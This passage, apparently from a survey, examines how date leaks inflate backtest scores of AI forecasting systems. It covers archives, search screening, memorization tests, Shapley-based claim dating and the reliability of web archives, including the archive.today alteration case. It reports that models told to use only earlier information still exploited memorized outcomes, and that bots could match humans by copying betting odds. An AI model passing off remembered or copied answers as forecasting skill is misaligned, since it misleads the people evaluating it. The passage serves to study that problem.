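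Ye and colleagues describe the archive as a set of monthly files captured when people posted, so later edits on the live site don't change the stored text. But the database checks when a post was created, not when the archive copied its text, and these times can't be identical for everything in the files. The researchers dropped posts with fewer than three comments and anything with a voting score below 5. A new post has no comments, so the archive must have recorded at least those counts some time after posting. If it also refreshed the text then, a post from before the as-of date could contain an edit from after it. With a separate capture time for the text, the researchers could rule this out.

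Selecting posts by votes could also introduce some hindsight. Readers may vote for an old prediction after it comes true, which would help it pass the threshold, while failed predictions stay below it. The effect is probably small if most votes arrive soon after a post appears.

The system has its own ranking, so today's Google results don't affect it. A language model turns each query and post into an embedding, and the database returns the posts whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on text from after a question's as-of date could bring later associations into the ranking. But this embedding model dates from 2025, and most of the as-of dates fall at the end of January 2026, so for those questions it can't have learned from later text.

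The choice of questions is a bigger concern. Ye and colleagues had a language model search the Reddit archive for evidence on each resolved market, and kept only markets where it found strong evidence for the actual outcome. From those they selected 216, with nearly equal numbers of yes and no outcomes. They wanted questions that Reddit users had discussed in advance, but this rule also removes questions on which those users were confidently wrong. A system that simply relies on the archive will therefore do better on the remaining questions than it would have done at the time.

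Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models tested, and the best improved from 0.234 to 0.179. Because of the selection rule, these gains probably overstate how much Reddit would help with ordinary questions. Even so, the archive worsened forecasts about entertainment. Most of those questions asked whether a certain song would top the Billboard chart, and models with the archive took fans' enthusiasm as evidence that it would.

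### Screening live pages

A frozen collection contains only what its makers thought to save. *FutureSim*, for example, gives its forecasters 7.36 million news articles from 141 sources and switches off web search. To reach more of the web, some researchers keep live search but have a language model check the results first.

In *OracleProto*, this model reads each result's title, address, stated date and excerpt, without knowing the question. A later audit found leaks in 1.37% of what remained. A forecaster in that test can make four searches with five results each. If each result independently has a 1.37% chance of containing a leak, a forecaster that uses all 20 will see at least one leak about 24% of the time, though many leaks will be irrelevant to the answer.

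Wang and colleagues combine both methods in FABench, which has 287 questions with an as-of date of 1 July 2026. Half of the results come from an archive of 20.1 million news pages captured before that date, along with old versions of Wikipedia articles. A keyword search ranks these pages using only word statistics from before the as-of date, much as Paleka and colleagues had proposed. The other half come from live search, after a language model given neither the question nor the outcome removes any page with unclear timing or information from after the as-of date.

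In the tests that used only live search, the screening removed 16.0% of 302,561 pages. El Lahib and colleagues found later information in 27% of pages for 2025. A lower share is expected with such a recent as-of date, but the two studies applied different rules. Wang and colleagues also had the same model review 3,087 pages again with more reasoning, and it found later information in 14 pages that it had previously accepted. This second review can't reveal mistakes that the model makes both times.

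A screening model with access to the outcome can remove forecasts because they were correct, which makes the system being tested look worse than it is. Wang and colleagues report that the filter in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) has this access, and that it once withheld a genuine forecast of award nominations, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast turned out to be right.

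FABench also gives some evidence that search is useful without leaks. All eight models with search tools forecast better when they could search only the archive, where every page was captured before the as-of date, than when they could not search at all. In the audit by El Lahib and colleagues, clean pages made no difference to GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts. The most likely reason is that it received a fixed set of pages, whereas the models in FABench could choose what to search for and follow up on what they found. The FABench models that read the most pages generally improved the most.

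### Live tests as a check

In a live test, forecasters answer questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no page can reveal the outcome, even if its date is wrong. But a live tournament takes months and has only a few hundred questions, while FutureSearch can test a change to its system on 1,907 old questions within hours, for about $2,000. With about 1,800 questions, the company can measure the difference in score between two systems to within about 0.003. The margin would be about 0.007 with 300 questions, which is larger than many of the differences between good systems.

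Metaculus runs a series of live tournaments called FutureEval, in which AI systems and professional forecasters answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. The score is zero if the teams did equally well and negative if the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score per question | Statistically significant lead for the professionals |
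|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was tiny compared with the variation between questions (p = 0.935). This doesn't prove that the teams were equally good, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so only the best bots came close to the professionals. They did so on questions whose answers nobody could have looked up, so leaks can't explain their performance, though leaks may have inflated many backtest scores.

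In 2024, researchers at the Center for AI Safety published *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*, a report based on a backtest with date-filtered search. In the third quarter of that year, professional forecasters clearly beat the best bots in Metaculus's live tournament. The tournament doesn't directly refute the report, because the bots were different systems answering different questions, but the live evidence at the time didn't support such a strong claim. Better models have since done well, but that doesn't make the old backtest sound.

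Live tests also have problems. Paleka and colleagues point out that a bot can match human forecasters without any independent skill by copying the current odds from a betting site. The human forecasts used for comparison can also be out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares current models with especially accurate human forecasters on another live benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from people who worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. FutureEval avoids this problem because its professionals compete in the same season as the bots.

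Researchers could use live tests to measure how much a backtest overstates a forecasting system's accuracy. They would record the system's forecasts on open questions, then run it again a year later on the same questions, with the same model and instructions, using date-filtered search. Any consistent improvement would have to come from the search results. A third run on pages saved at the time of the first would show how much of the improvement a frozen collection prevents.

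## Separating remembered outcomes from forecasting skill in a model's score

Saving old pages keeps later information out of a forecaster's search results, but it can't remove what the model learned in training. Suppose a researcher asks a model, as of March 2022, whether the town will close the bridge before 2024. If the training data runs to 2025, it may include newspaper reports of the June 2023 closure as well as the museum's silently edited page. Any text written between the as-of date and the training cutoff can contain information about the outcome, even if the question itself never appears in the data, and so can an edited page that still shows an old date.

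### Predicting what nobody could have known

A model can earn the same score by remembering an outcome as by forecasting it skilfully. In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) avoided this problem by testing a model on things that nobody could have predicted. Forecasting skill can't explain consistently correct answers on such a test.

In one test, Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, received the opening remarks of 1,000 corporate earnings calls from September to November 2019 and predicted each company's risks for 2020. The term "COVID-19" did not exist yet, but it appeared in 6.8% of the answers when the prompt told the model to consider only information available by the time of the call, and in 12.2% without that instruction.

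"Pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 8.0% of the answers, compared with 2.2% when the researchers repeated the test with calls from 2018 and risks for 2019. A model could therefore list a pandemic as a risk without any information about COVID-19, so only the increase suggests leakage. An answer that includes the name "COVID-19" is much stronger evidence of leakage.

Sarkar and Vafa also asked the model to pick the winners of 732 races for the US House of Representatives between 2014 and 2022, using the candidates' biographies from the website Ballotpedia. The model was right 70% to 80% of the time even in races won by 2% or less. Researchers usually treat the results of such close races as coin tosses.

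This result may not come entirely from the training data. Sarkar and Vafa downloaded the biographies but don't mention using versions from before each election. A biography may change once a candidate takes office, so the prompts could have contained hints about the winner. Most of the biographies probably didn't state the result, or the model would have scored close to 100%, but a fuller account of one candidate's career might still have helped it. Using only versions from before each election would have ruled this out.

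These tests can reveal leakage but can't show that a model is free of it. A model that never mentions COVID-19 may still rate videoconferencing companies more highly because of what it learned about 2020. Removing names from the text doesn't reliably prevent this. GPT-4 identified the company in 70% of a sample of calls after the researchers removed the company's name, and in 61% after they also removed its products.

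Sarkar and Vafa also point out that the way someone selects old text can reveal what happened later. If a collection of financial news covers only companies that survived until a later date, a model trained on it will expect small companies to do better than they really did, even if every article has the right date and its original wording.

### Why scores on either side of the cutoff are not enough

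Sarkar and Vafa recommended, at a minimum, reporting results separately for events before and after the training cutoff. They warned that a difference between the two might only mean that one period was easier to predict. Many researchers nevertheless treat a better score before the cutoff as a sign of leakage.

Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this check can fail badly. A model's training data legitimately contains more information about the period around its cutoff than about later periods. If the data ends in December 2025, it covers the campaign for a January 2026 election but may not include the candidates for an election that November. The model's accuracy will therefore tend to fall as questions get further past the cutoff, even if it has memorized no outcomes.

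The researchers tested five leading models on resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting benchmark ForecastBench. Each model answered only questions that resolved at least 30 days after its declared cutoff. They compared each model's Brier scores with those of human forecasts recorded before the outcomes, then split the questions into an earlier and a later half. Relative to the human forecasts, four of the five models (GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6) did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061, which an auditor would have read as leakage.

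The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had the latest cutoff and therefore the shortest test period, from March to July 2026. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to those months, every gap shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. They conclude that the size of the gap depends on the length of the period the questions cover.

They also take this as support for the declared cutoffs, but this argument is weaker. If GPT-5's training data had continued for a few months after its declared cutoff of September 2024, the model could have memorized some of the questions in the earlier half of its test. Restricting the test to 2026 would have removed those questions and shrunk the gap anyway. Starting each model's test at its release date would be safer.

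The more general argument doesn't depend on these five models. Let m be a model's average Brier score on questions from before its cutoff, and let the inflation be the amount by which leakage has lowered that score. The model's honest score can't be better than m if leakage only helps, and it can't be worse than 1, the maximum. So all that the scores establish is:

0 ≤ inflation ≤ 1 − m

If a model's measured score m is 0.18, leakage could have lowered it by anything from 0 to 0.82. Adding more questions makes the estimate of m more precise but doesn't narrow that range. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't prove that a backtest is free of leakage either. A model that scores 0.18 in both periods might have no leakage, or the older questions might have been harder and leakage might have lowered its score on them from 0.22 to 0.18.

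### How much a partial memory helps

Leakage can improve a score considerably even if the model doesn't remember the outcome clearly. Let p be the model's honest forecast and y the outcome, 1 or 0. Suppose that leaked information moves the forecast a fraction w of the way from p to y. The new forecast is:

(1 − w)p + wy

Its distance from the outcome is (1 − w)(p − y), so its Brier score is (1 − w)²b, where b = (p − y)² is the honest score. The leak therefore saves:

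b − (1 − w)²b = b(2w − w²)

For an event that happened, a forecast of 0.3 made without leaked information has a Brier score of 0.49. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, it becomes 0.65 and the score falls to 0.1225. That drop is 75% of the improvement that perfect memory of the outcome would have given.

| Fraction of the way to the outcome (w) | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the maximum gain |
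|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.4900 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.3969 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.2401 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.1225 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

Because the Brier score squares the error, the first small shift toward the true outcome improves the score most. Vague edits therefore distort the score more than they appear to. If the museum's sentence about the east pier raised a model's forecast of a closure from 0.30 to only 0.37, the model's score would improve by almost a fifth as much as if it had known the closure happened.

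The gain also depends on b. If the honest forecast was 0.9, b is 0.01, and even perfect memory of the outcome can improve the score by at most 0.01. Leakage therefore improves the score most on questions whose outcomes were surprising and well covered in the training text. These are often the questions that researchers most want to use as evidence of skill.

The formula assumes that leaked information always moves the forecast towards the truth. A false report or a badly edited page could move it the other way.

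### Two ways to estimate the inflation

Scores alone can't measure leakage, so Zhang and Stadie use outside information. One of their methods relies on a known training cutoff. A model's legitimate knowledge should fade gradually from month to month, while its memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff. If its scores suddenly get worse for questions that resolve just after that date, the size of the change is an estimate of the leakage just before it.

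This comparison requires an accurate declared cutoff and similar questions on either side of it. It also provides little evidence about older questions. The jump may be small because few pages about the last weeks before the cutoff had reached the training data, even though the model can recall events from a year earlier very well. Some questions that resolve just after the cutoff may also have been practically settled before it, which reduces the jump further.

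The other method uses a second model, the control, that can't have memorized any of the outcomes. Suppose the model under test has a Brier score of 0.14 before its cutoff and 0.20 after it, while the control goes from 0.19 to 0.22 on the same questions. The tested model got worse by 0.06 and the control by 0.03. The difference, 0.03, is the estimated inflation, and adding it to the tested model's pre-cutoff score gives a corrected score of 0.17.

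The control can be less accurate than the tested model, but the two models' accuracy without leakage has to change by the same amount between the two periods. If the control is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge, its accuracy hardly changes, which makes the leakage look larger than it is. The small date-bounded models in *DatedGPT* would have this problem if used as controls for a current frontier model.

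*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a test for models whose answer probabilities are available. Researchers use those probabilities to estimate how strongly the model has memorized each case, then check whether its forecasts are more informative for the cases it has memorized more strongly. This pattern could also arise because the strongly memorized cases involve famous companies, so the researchers repeat the test on outcomes from after the training cutoff. The pattern should disappear in those later outcomes if memory caused it, but at least partly remain if fame did.

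### Planting leaks in twin models

Nobody knows how much leakage there is in a commercial model's score, so Zhang and Stadie first tested their methods on models to which they had added leakage themselves. They trained two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B, on about 95 million tokens that included news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The documents stated the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other but were otherwise the same, so both copies learned the same background. The number of documents per question varied at random from none to 64.

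The copy that had seen outcomes scored better by about 0.01 on questions with one document, about 0.04 with 16 and 0.063 with 64, but not significantly differently on questions with none. With 64 documents, the gain ranged from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions to 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula predicted most of these gains reasonably well but overestimated the largest, because the model's forecasts moved less far towards the outcome on the hardest questions.

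The jump method also found the leak at the right date. The copy that had seen outcomes showed a jump of 0.052, compared with 0.012 for its twin, but the true inflation was only 0.024 per question. About 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", so the model had learned to favour "no" in general. This hardly hurt its forecasts on the earlier questions but made them worse on later ones, where "yes" was more common. A jump can therefore reflect worse scores after the cutoff as well as inflated scores before it.

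The planted documents stated the outcomes plainly, but silently edited pages often don't. Researchers could repeat the experiment with old pages that later gained a sentence of hindsight, and compare the effect with that of an ordinary news report. Using real edits would also show whether a vague sentence on one page has a measurable effect among millions of other documents.

### Results for current models

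The researchers then applied the methods to commercial and open models.

| Comparison | Models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jump at each model's own cutoff, with MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 as controls | DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | No significant jump |
| Change around July 2025, with GPT-5 as the control | Qwen3.5, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, MiniMax-M3 | No significant inflation |
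| Jump at the cutoff, compared with forecasts that related OpenAI models made before the outcomes | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | 0.078 for GPT-5.5; not significant for GPT-5.4 |
| Jump at the cutoff on dated programming problems | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.0 and 9.5 percentage points |

The negative results don't rule out substantial leakage. Depending on the model, the tests could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.05 to 0.11, which is more than the difference between many forecasting systems. Qwen3.5's training data also probably includes text from both before and after July 2025. If the model had memorized outcomes equally well on both sides of that date, the comparison would not have detected the leakage.

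The estimate for Qwen3.5 changed with the choice of control. It was 0.020 with GPT-5 and rose to 0.055 when Zhang and Stadie deliberately substituted the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, although neither figure was significant.

The result for GPT-5.5 is the best evidence of leakage in a current model's forecasts. The comparison forecasts came from ForecastBench's archive and can't contain leaked outcomes, because GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1 made them while the questions were still open. The jump appeared at GPT-5.5's declared cutoff of December 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.057 to 0.124. But only 60 questions fell in the 90 days before the cutoff, and the same method produced jumps of up to 0.048 at dates when there should have been none.

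Compared with MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 had a smaller jump of 0.034, which was not significant. Both controls have cutoffs in January 2026, so they may have memorized the same outcomes, which would hide part of the effect. Zhang and Stadie call their finding a sign of leakage at the cutoff and don't calculate a corrected score from it. In their planted test, the jump was about twice the true inflation, so subtracting the full 0.078 from GPT-5.5's advantage could overcorrect.

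### Dating each claim in a model's reasoning

A score can suggest that a model used later information, but it doesn't show which information. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, look for that information in the model's written reasoning. They split the reasoning into separate claims and estimate when each claim first became public. A claim counts as leaked if that date is after the as-of date.

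They also measure how much each claim affects the forecast's score. A program gives the model different subsets of the claims, asks for a new forecast each time, and averages the change in score from including a given claim. This average is the claim's Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. The leakage rate is the leaked claims' share of the total of these values, ignoring plus and minus signs. If three claims have values of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 and only the first is leaked, the rate is 50%.

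In one test, Qwen3.5 had to predict, as of 1 September 2018, whether Elon Musk would face sanctions for a tweet about buying out Tesla. Its reasoning contained seven claims. Three described his settlement with the US financial regulator and gave dates in late August, but the check corrected these to 29 September, after the cutoff. Another gave the size of his fine, which answered the question. The leakage rate was 46%.

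Zhang and colleagues applied the measure to 1,942 questions whose outcomes came before the models' cutoffs and 827 whose outcomes came after. They told every model to use only information from before the as-of date.

| Questions and method | Qwen3.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes after the cutoff, no search | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Outcomes before the cutoff, no search | 5.2% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
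| Outcomes before the cutoff, date-filtered search | 13.1% | 8.9% | 4.7% |
| Outcomes before the cutoff, search and removal of leaked claims | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The first two rows suggest that the measure responds to memorized outcomes. The last row is less impressive than it looks because TimeSPEC, the system that removes leaked claims, uses much the same dating procedure as the evaluation, including the same instructions to a language model. If that procedure misdates a claim both times, the claim stays in the reasoning and doesn't count as a leak.

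Removing claims can also make a model less accurate for reasons unrelated to leakage. In another test, models had to predict the basketball player Kevin Durant's next salary as if it were a week before he signed a contract worth about $41 million a year. TimeSPEC answered $29.5 million, which Zhang and colleagues present as an honest error. Yet one claim they accept as public at the time was that the maximum salary for a player with his experience was about $39.9 million. A careful forecaster could have come much closer without knowing about the contract.

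The larger limitation is that the method can examine only what the model writes down. In the earlier experiments on instructed ignorance, reasoning models rarely mentioned later facts but still did better on outcomes they could have memorized. TimeSPEC relies on the same kind of instruction for its final forecast. It gives a model the approved claims and tells it to use nothing else, so memorized outcomes can still affect the result.

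### When the evidence for a date is an edited page

The check also depends on the dates of web pages. For most claims, a language model first judges whether the forecaster's date is plausible. If the date is missing or doubtful, the system searches the web, and a model estimates the earliest reliable date from excerpts of up to three results. Zhang and colleagues cite page edits as one reason date-filtered search leaks later information, but their check has no separate way to detect these edits.

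A claim that the town closed the bridge in June 2023 would probably avoid this problem because the event rule gives it a date regardless of what the page says, but the rule doesn't cover the museum's sentence about the east pier. Suppose a forecaster working as of March 2022 writes that local sources have long considered the east pier the weakest part of the bridge, and gives 2017 as the date. The check may accept this as plausible without searching. If it does search, it may find the museum's page with its stated date of 2017 and approve the claim. The edited page would then be the source of both the hindsight and the evidence that it was old.

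Consulting more pages doesn't necessarily help, because the check uses the earliest date among them. If two newspaper articles from July 2023 make the same point about the pier, the museum's page still has the earliest date, and that one wrong date is enough to let the claim through. Using the latest date would be worse. People keep repeating old facts on new pages, so the check would reject most of the legitimate evidence. Even the present rule can reject legitimate evidence if the only page the search finds has a renewed date.

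Training a model to avoid later evidence still requires correct dates. *TEMPO* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason only from facts that predate each question's as-of date, on the view that the model can know later facts as long as it doesn't use them. If the training accepted the sentence about the east pier as evidence from 2017, the model would learn that using that sentence was allowed.

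A stricter check would apply the capture rule to undated claims and accept only those found in a trustworthy capture from before the as-of date, but it would also reject many genuine ones.

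## What a web archive can and cannot prove

The capture rule depends on the capture being reliable, so before trusting one, a reader needs to know how the archive fetched the page, who could have changed the stored copy, and what the archive's software does when it displays that copy.

### How an archive captures and displays a page

Suppose an Internet Archive crawler requests the museum's page about the bridge, and the museum's server sends back the page's code. The archive saves this response with the address and the time, usually in a standard file format called WARC. The crawler then requests the images, style sheets and scripts that the code refers to, and the archive saves each as a separate record with its own time.

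When a reader later asks for the page, the archive's software retrieves the stored code and changes the addresses in it so that the browser loads the stored images and scripts instead of the live ones. The browser then assembles the page from these parts. Archivists call this replay. The address of each capture in the Wayback Machine includes a 14-digit timestamp, according to Wikipedia's *Help:Using the Wayback Machine*. For example, 20180501125952 means 12:59:52 on 1 May 2018.

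According to Archive Team, a volunteer group that saves endangered websites, the service archive.today opens each page in a browser that runs its scripts, then saves the finished layout as a static page along with a screenshot. It doesn't keep the original style sheets and scripts as separate files. This reduces the risk that a saved page combines parts from different dates, but leaves outsiders less to compare with what the publisher's server sent.

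An archive's capture records what one server sent to one crawler at one moment, so readers may have received something else. *'We Have Always Been at War With Eastasia'* (2026), a conference talk on attacks against web archives, describes an "evasive publisher" who can hide pages from archives or selectively deceive them.

### Requesting a page by date

Readers can browse an archive's captures by hand, but a researcher with thousands of pages to check needs a program. *HTTP Framework for Time-Based Access to Resource States* (Van de Sompel, Nelson and Sanderson, 2013), also known as RFC 7089, defines Memento, a standard way for programs to request captures of a page by date.

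The program sends the page's original address and a target date, and the archive directs it to a capture, normally the one nearest that date. The copy's Memento-Datetime header gives its capture time. A program can also request a TimeMap, which lists all the captures of a page that the archive has on record. Since many archives follow the standard, a program can merge their lists into one chronological list of the page's known captures.

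The capture nearest to a backtest's as-of date can be the wrong one to use, because it may have been made after that date. Suppose an archive captured the museum's page on 10 February and 5 July 2022, and the as-of date is 1 June. A request for the nearest version returns the July capture, which is 34 days away, compared with 111 for the February one. If the archive holds only the capture from February 2024, even a request for 2018 returns that one. A program can avoid this error by reading the TimeMap, picking the last capture before the as-of date, and treating the page as missing if there isn't one.

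Publishers can also use the Memento standard for old versions of pages on their own sites. Memento's guide for site owners describes how to mark a page as frozen, meaning that its content will no longer change at that address. This mark would help anyone dating a text, but it is still the publisher's claim.

### Narrowing down the date of an edit

Two captures can narrow down when a passage first appeared on a page. If the last capture without the passage and the first capture with it are both complete and authentic, someone added the passage after the earlier capture and no later than the other. Journalists used this method to date an addition to a Dominic Cummings blog post to a four-day period. The interval dates only the addition to the page, since the words themselves may be older.

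Internet Archive's *Digital archives* (2024) describes an edit discovered through archived copies. The sixth reason listed in a New York Times article was about choosing death as a solution to a debt burden. The newspaper later replaced that item without a notice and kept the original publication date, but the Wayback Machine had several earlier versions of the page.

Finding the two captures takes little work, even for a page with a long history. A reader can open the middle capture, check for the passage, discard half of the list and repeat. With 200 captures, this takes at most eight checks. The search works only if the publisher added the passage once and left it there. If the publisher removed and restored the passage, the search may find the second addition and miss the first.

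Web archives often miss short-lived versions of a page. If an archive captures a page every 30 days and a version stays online for three days, the chance that the archive captures that version is 10%.

A sitemap or the page's own metadata can shorten the interval. Suppose the museum's page has a capture from November 2018 without the sentence about the closure and one from February 2024 with it. The event rule moves the start of the interval to June 2023. If the museum's sitemap, also captured in February 2024, gives 12 July 2023 as the page's last modification, and that date is right, the sentence was there by then and the interval shrinks to a few weeks. But if someone had corrected a comma in January 2024, the sitemap would show January instead of July.

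These dates come from the publisher, and they don't always mean what a reader would expect. Mark Graham, director of the Wayback Machine, published an article on the technology site Techdirt on 17 February 2026. Its metadata gives the publication time as 23:24 UTC and the last modification as 21:54 UTC, an hour and a half earlier. Most likely someone finished the text and scheduled it to appear later, so both times may be correct. Even an Internet Archive help page, about publishers that block the Wayback Machine, gives two different dates for its own last update, 26 June 2026 at the end of the page and 19 May 2026 in a reading list.

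### Missing captures

An archive can't establish both the earliest and latest possible dates of an edit if it has no capture from before the edit. It has no such capture of the museum's page in the original example, and saving the page today would not supply one.

Captures can also disappear from public view. Site owners have long been able to keep archives out with a robots.txt file, which tells crawlers what they may fetch. According to The Intercept (2023), the Internet Archive announced in 2017 that it would stop following these files and that owners could instead request exclusion by email. The Intercept found some New York Times stories missing from the Wayback Machine and suspected that the newspaper had made such requests. It also reported that reputation management firms know about this option.

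The lack of an early capture is weak evidence that a page didn't exist yet or that a passage is recent, because the archive may never have visited the page, or the owner may have asked it to hide the copies. Such a request is worth noting when the owner claims to have predicted something, though it may have an innocent reason, such as copyright or privacy.

### Pages assembled from different dates

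Because an archive stores the parts of a page separately, each with its own capture time, a replayed page can combine parts that never appeared together. Suppose the Internet Archive captured the museum's text in November 2018 but did not capture the diagram beside it until August 2023, after the museum had marked the east pier in red. A reader who opens the 2018 capture may see the old text with the new diagram. The page's address gives only the text's capture time, so the reader may wrongly conclude that the museum had identified the weak pier by 2018.

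Scripts can cause a bigger error. If the archive's software fails to redirect one of a page's requests, the reader's browser may fetch current material from the live web and display it inside the old page. For example, a 2018 article might appear with this morning's headlines listed below it.

Lerner, Kohno and Roesner studied whether someone could exploit such weaknesses on purpose in *Rewriting History*, a 2017 security paper. They found three kinds of weakness: archived pages could load live content, material from unrelated sites could interfere because the archive served it all from one place, and an outsider could sometimes supply a part missing from the archive. As a test, they changed some of the text and images that visitors saw on a 2011 capture of the Reuters website. They used implausible replacements and switched the demonstration off once it had worked.

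The attacks did not require breaking into the archive's servers, and most changed only how pages were displayed, not the stored files. A large share of archived pages had at least one of the weaknesses, but in most cases only the owner of a particular web domain could have exploited it. The Internet Archive quickly began sending browsers an instruction not to load live content into archived pages, which blocks much of the first kind of attack. It also began showing how far each part's capture time is from the page's, so a reader of the museum's page could find out that the diagram is from 2023.

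Researchers checking a page's wording can avoid many of these problems by reading the stored code of the main page instead of its replay. This works less well for pages that load their text through scripts, since the main file may contain almost none of that text.

Replay can also change when nobody interferes. *The Disintegration Loops* (Nelson, 2026), by Michael Nelson, a computer scientist and co-author of the Memento standard, compares how the archive perma.cc displayed one capture in 2019 and in 2026. The two looked different, which Nelson attributes to improvements in the replay software, since the stored files had surely stayed the same. Such changes mostly make old pages look more like the originals, but they may also lead two honest people who open the same capture in different years to describe it differently.

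### The archive.today affair

All these errors can occur even when an archivist tries to preserve a page faithfully. In early 2026, Wikipedia editors found that one archivist had deliberately changed archived pages.

The operator of archive.today is anonymous. In 2023 the blogger Jani Patokallio published a post that tried to identify the people behind the service. In January 2026, archive.today added code to its CAPTCHA page that made visitors' browsers send requests to Patokallio's blog, in an attempt to overwhelm it. English Wikipedia had about 695,000 links to archive.today on some 400,000 pages, according to heise's *Hundreds of thousands of links*, so Wikipedia readers could unknowingly take part in the attack.

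On 7 February, Wikipedia's editors opened a formal discussion about whether to keep using archive.today. *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*, by Mitchsavl, reports that the main argument for keeping it was that many sources survived only there. On 18 February, evidence emerged that archive.today had altered some of its captures. Two days later the discussion closed with a consensus to stop using the service, remove the links and eventually block new ones.

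The alteration was small. In one capture, which archive.today dated to 30 May 2021, the comment form on a blog page displayed the name of the account that had opened the page. Someone replaced that name with Patokallio's and later changed it back. Nelson doubts that this achieved anything and calls it a petty response to the dispute, but also says it is the first known case of a major web archive maliciously altering its contents.

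Editors used other archives to prove that the page had changed. One used the Japanese archive megalodon.jp to capture archive.today's page while it showed Patokallio's name. Another used Ghostarchive to save a page of Google results as evidence that the original name had returned. In February 2026, a capture that archive.today dated to a single moment in 2021 had therefore shown two different names, at least one of which was false. A software update wouldn't replace one person's name with another's, though it might shift a menu or lose an image.

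This worked only because editors were already suspicious and acted before the name changed back. If they had looked a few days later, they would have found a normal page. An alteration that nobody had a reason to look for would also go unnoticed. No one has reported a systematic check of archive.today's other captures.

The editors disagreed about how much one case proved. In the comments under Mitchsavl's article, an editor objected that the circumstances were unusual and therefore weak evidence about the rest of the archive. Mitchsavl replied that the operator had a history of malicious practices, and pointed to earlier discussions about an unapproved bot that had added the archive's links to Wikipedia. Mitchsavl had earlier told a different editor that an operator willing to alter pages in a quarrel might also use an automated tool to alter large parts of the collection. Altered pages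 are probably rare, as the objection suggests, since the known alterations are a tiny share of hundreds of thousands of pages. But a reader cannot tell from a single archive.today capture whether it was altered, and captures are mostly useful in disputes, where someone may have a motive to change them.

French Wikipedia also blocked the service. An administrator for all the Wikimedia projects declined to block it on all of them, because one community's decision was not enough.

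According to a Tom's Hardware report copied by 3dtested, 15% of the links, or roughly 104,000, cannot be replaced if they are removed. Replacing the others can also lose evidence about dates. If an editor swaps a 2021 capture for one that another archive made in 2026, the link works again, but the new copy may contain five years of silent edits. If the editor deletes the archive link because the original page is still online, readers see whatever version the publisher currently shows. A replacement keeps the evidence only if it is about as old as the capture it replaces.

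Some editors suggested copying archive.today's pages to Wikipedia's own servers without the scripts. That would have protected readers' computers and kept the sources, but Wikipedia, a more trusted host, would also have preserved any alterations still on the pages.

### Publishers that block the Internet Archive

While trust in one archive collapsed, the largest, the Internet Archive, was losing access to news. In January 2026, Nieman Lab reported that 241 news sites had disallowed at least one crawler associated with the Internet Archive. Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, put the number at 382 in May. Of those 382 sites, 342 were local and 93% were in the United States. Many belonged to large chains such as USA Today Co., McClatchy and Tribune Publishing. heise's *Fighting AI training* names Spain's El País and France's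 Le Monde among the European newspapers on the list.

The increase of 141 sites, or 59%, may include older blocks that the January count missed, because for the May count Deck and Tameez added crawler names and checked some sites outside the database they had used in January. Some blocks may also have no effect, since the count includes sites that exclude a crawler called "ia_archiver-web.archive.org", which Graham says the Wayback Machine doesn't use. But the sample covers only part of the American local press, so the total number of sites trying to block the archive is probably higher.

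Publishers fear that AI companies shut out of newspapers' own sites will take the articles from the archive instead. Robert Hahn, who is in charge of licensing at The Guardian, told Nieman Lab that the archive's programming interface would be an obvious place to extract the newspaper's content, according to Engadget's *Publishers are blocking the Internet Archive*. The New York Times objects that the Wayback Machine gives "unfettered access" to its articles without permission. Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, worries about small AI developers as well as the big companies. Several of these publishers are suing AI companies over the use of their articles, and others sell licences, which are worth less if the same text is free elsewhere.

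Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* quotes Nieman Lab's account of how several publishers restrict the archive to different degrees. The Guardian filters its articles out of the Wayback Machine's URL search but leaves its homepages and topic pages. The New York Times blocks the archive's crawlers. For the Des Moines Register, a USA Today Co. newspaper, the Wayback Machine returns a message that the URL "has been excluded".

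A newspaper that only blocks crawlers may still have years of public captures from before the block, which readers can use to check older articles. When an archive excludes a site altogether, the public also loses access to the old captures, including those that could have exposed a silent edit in 2015.

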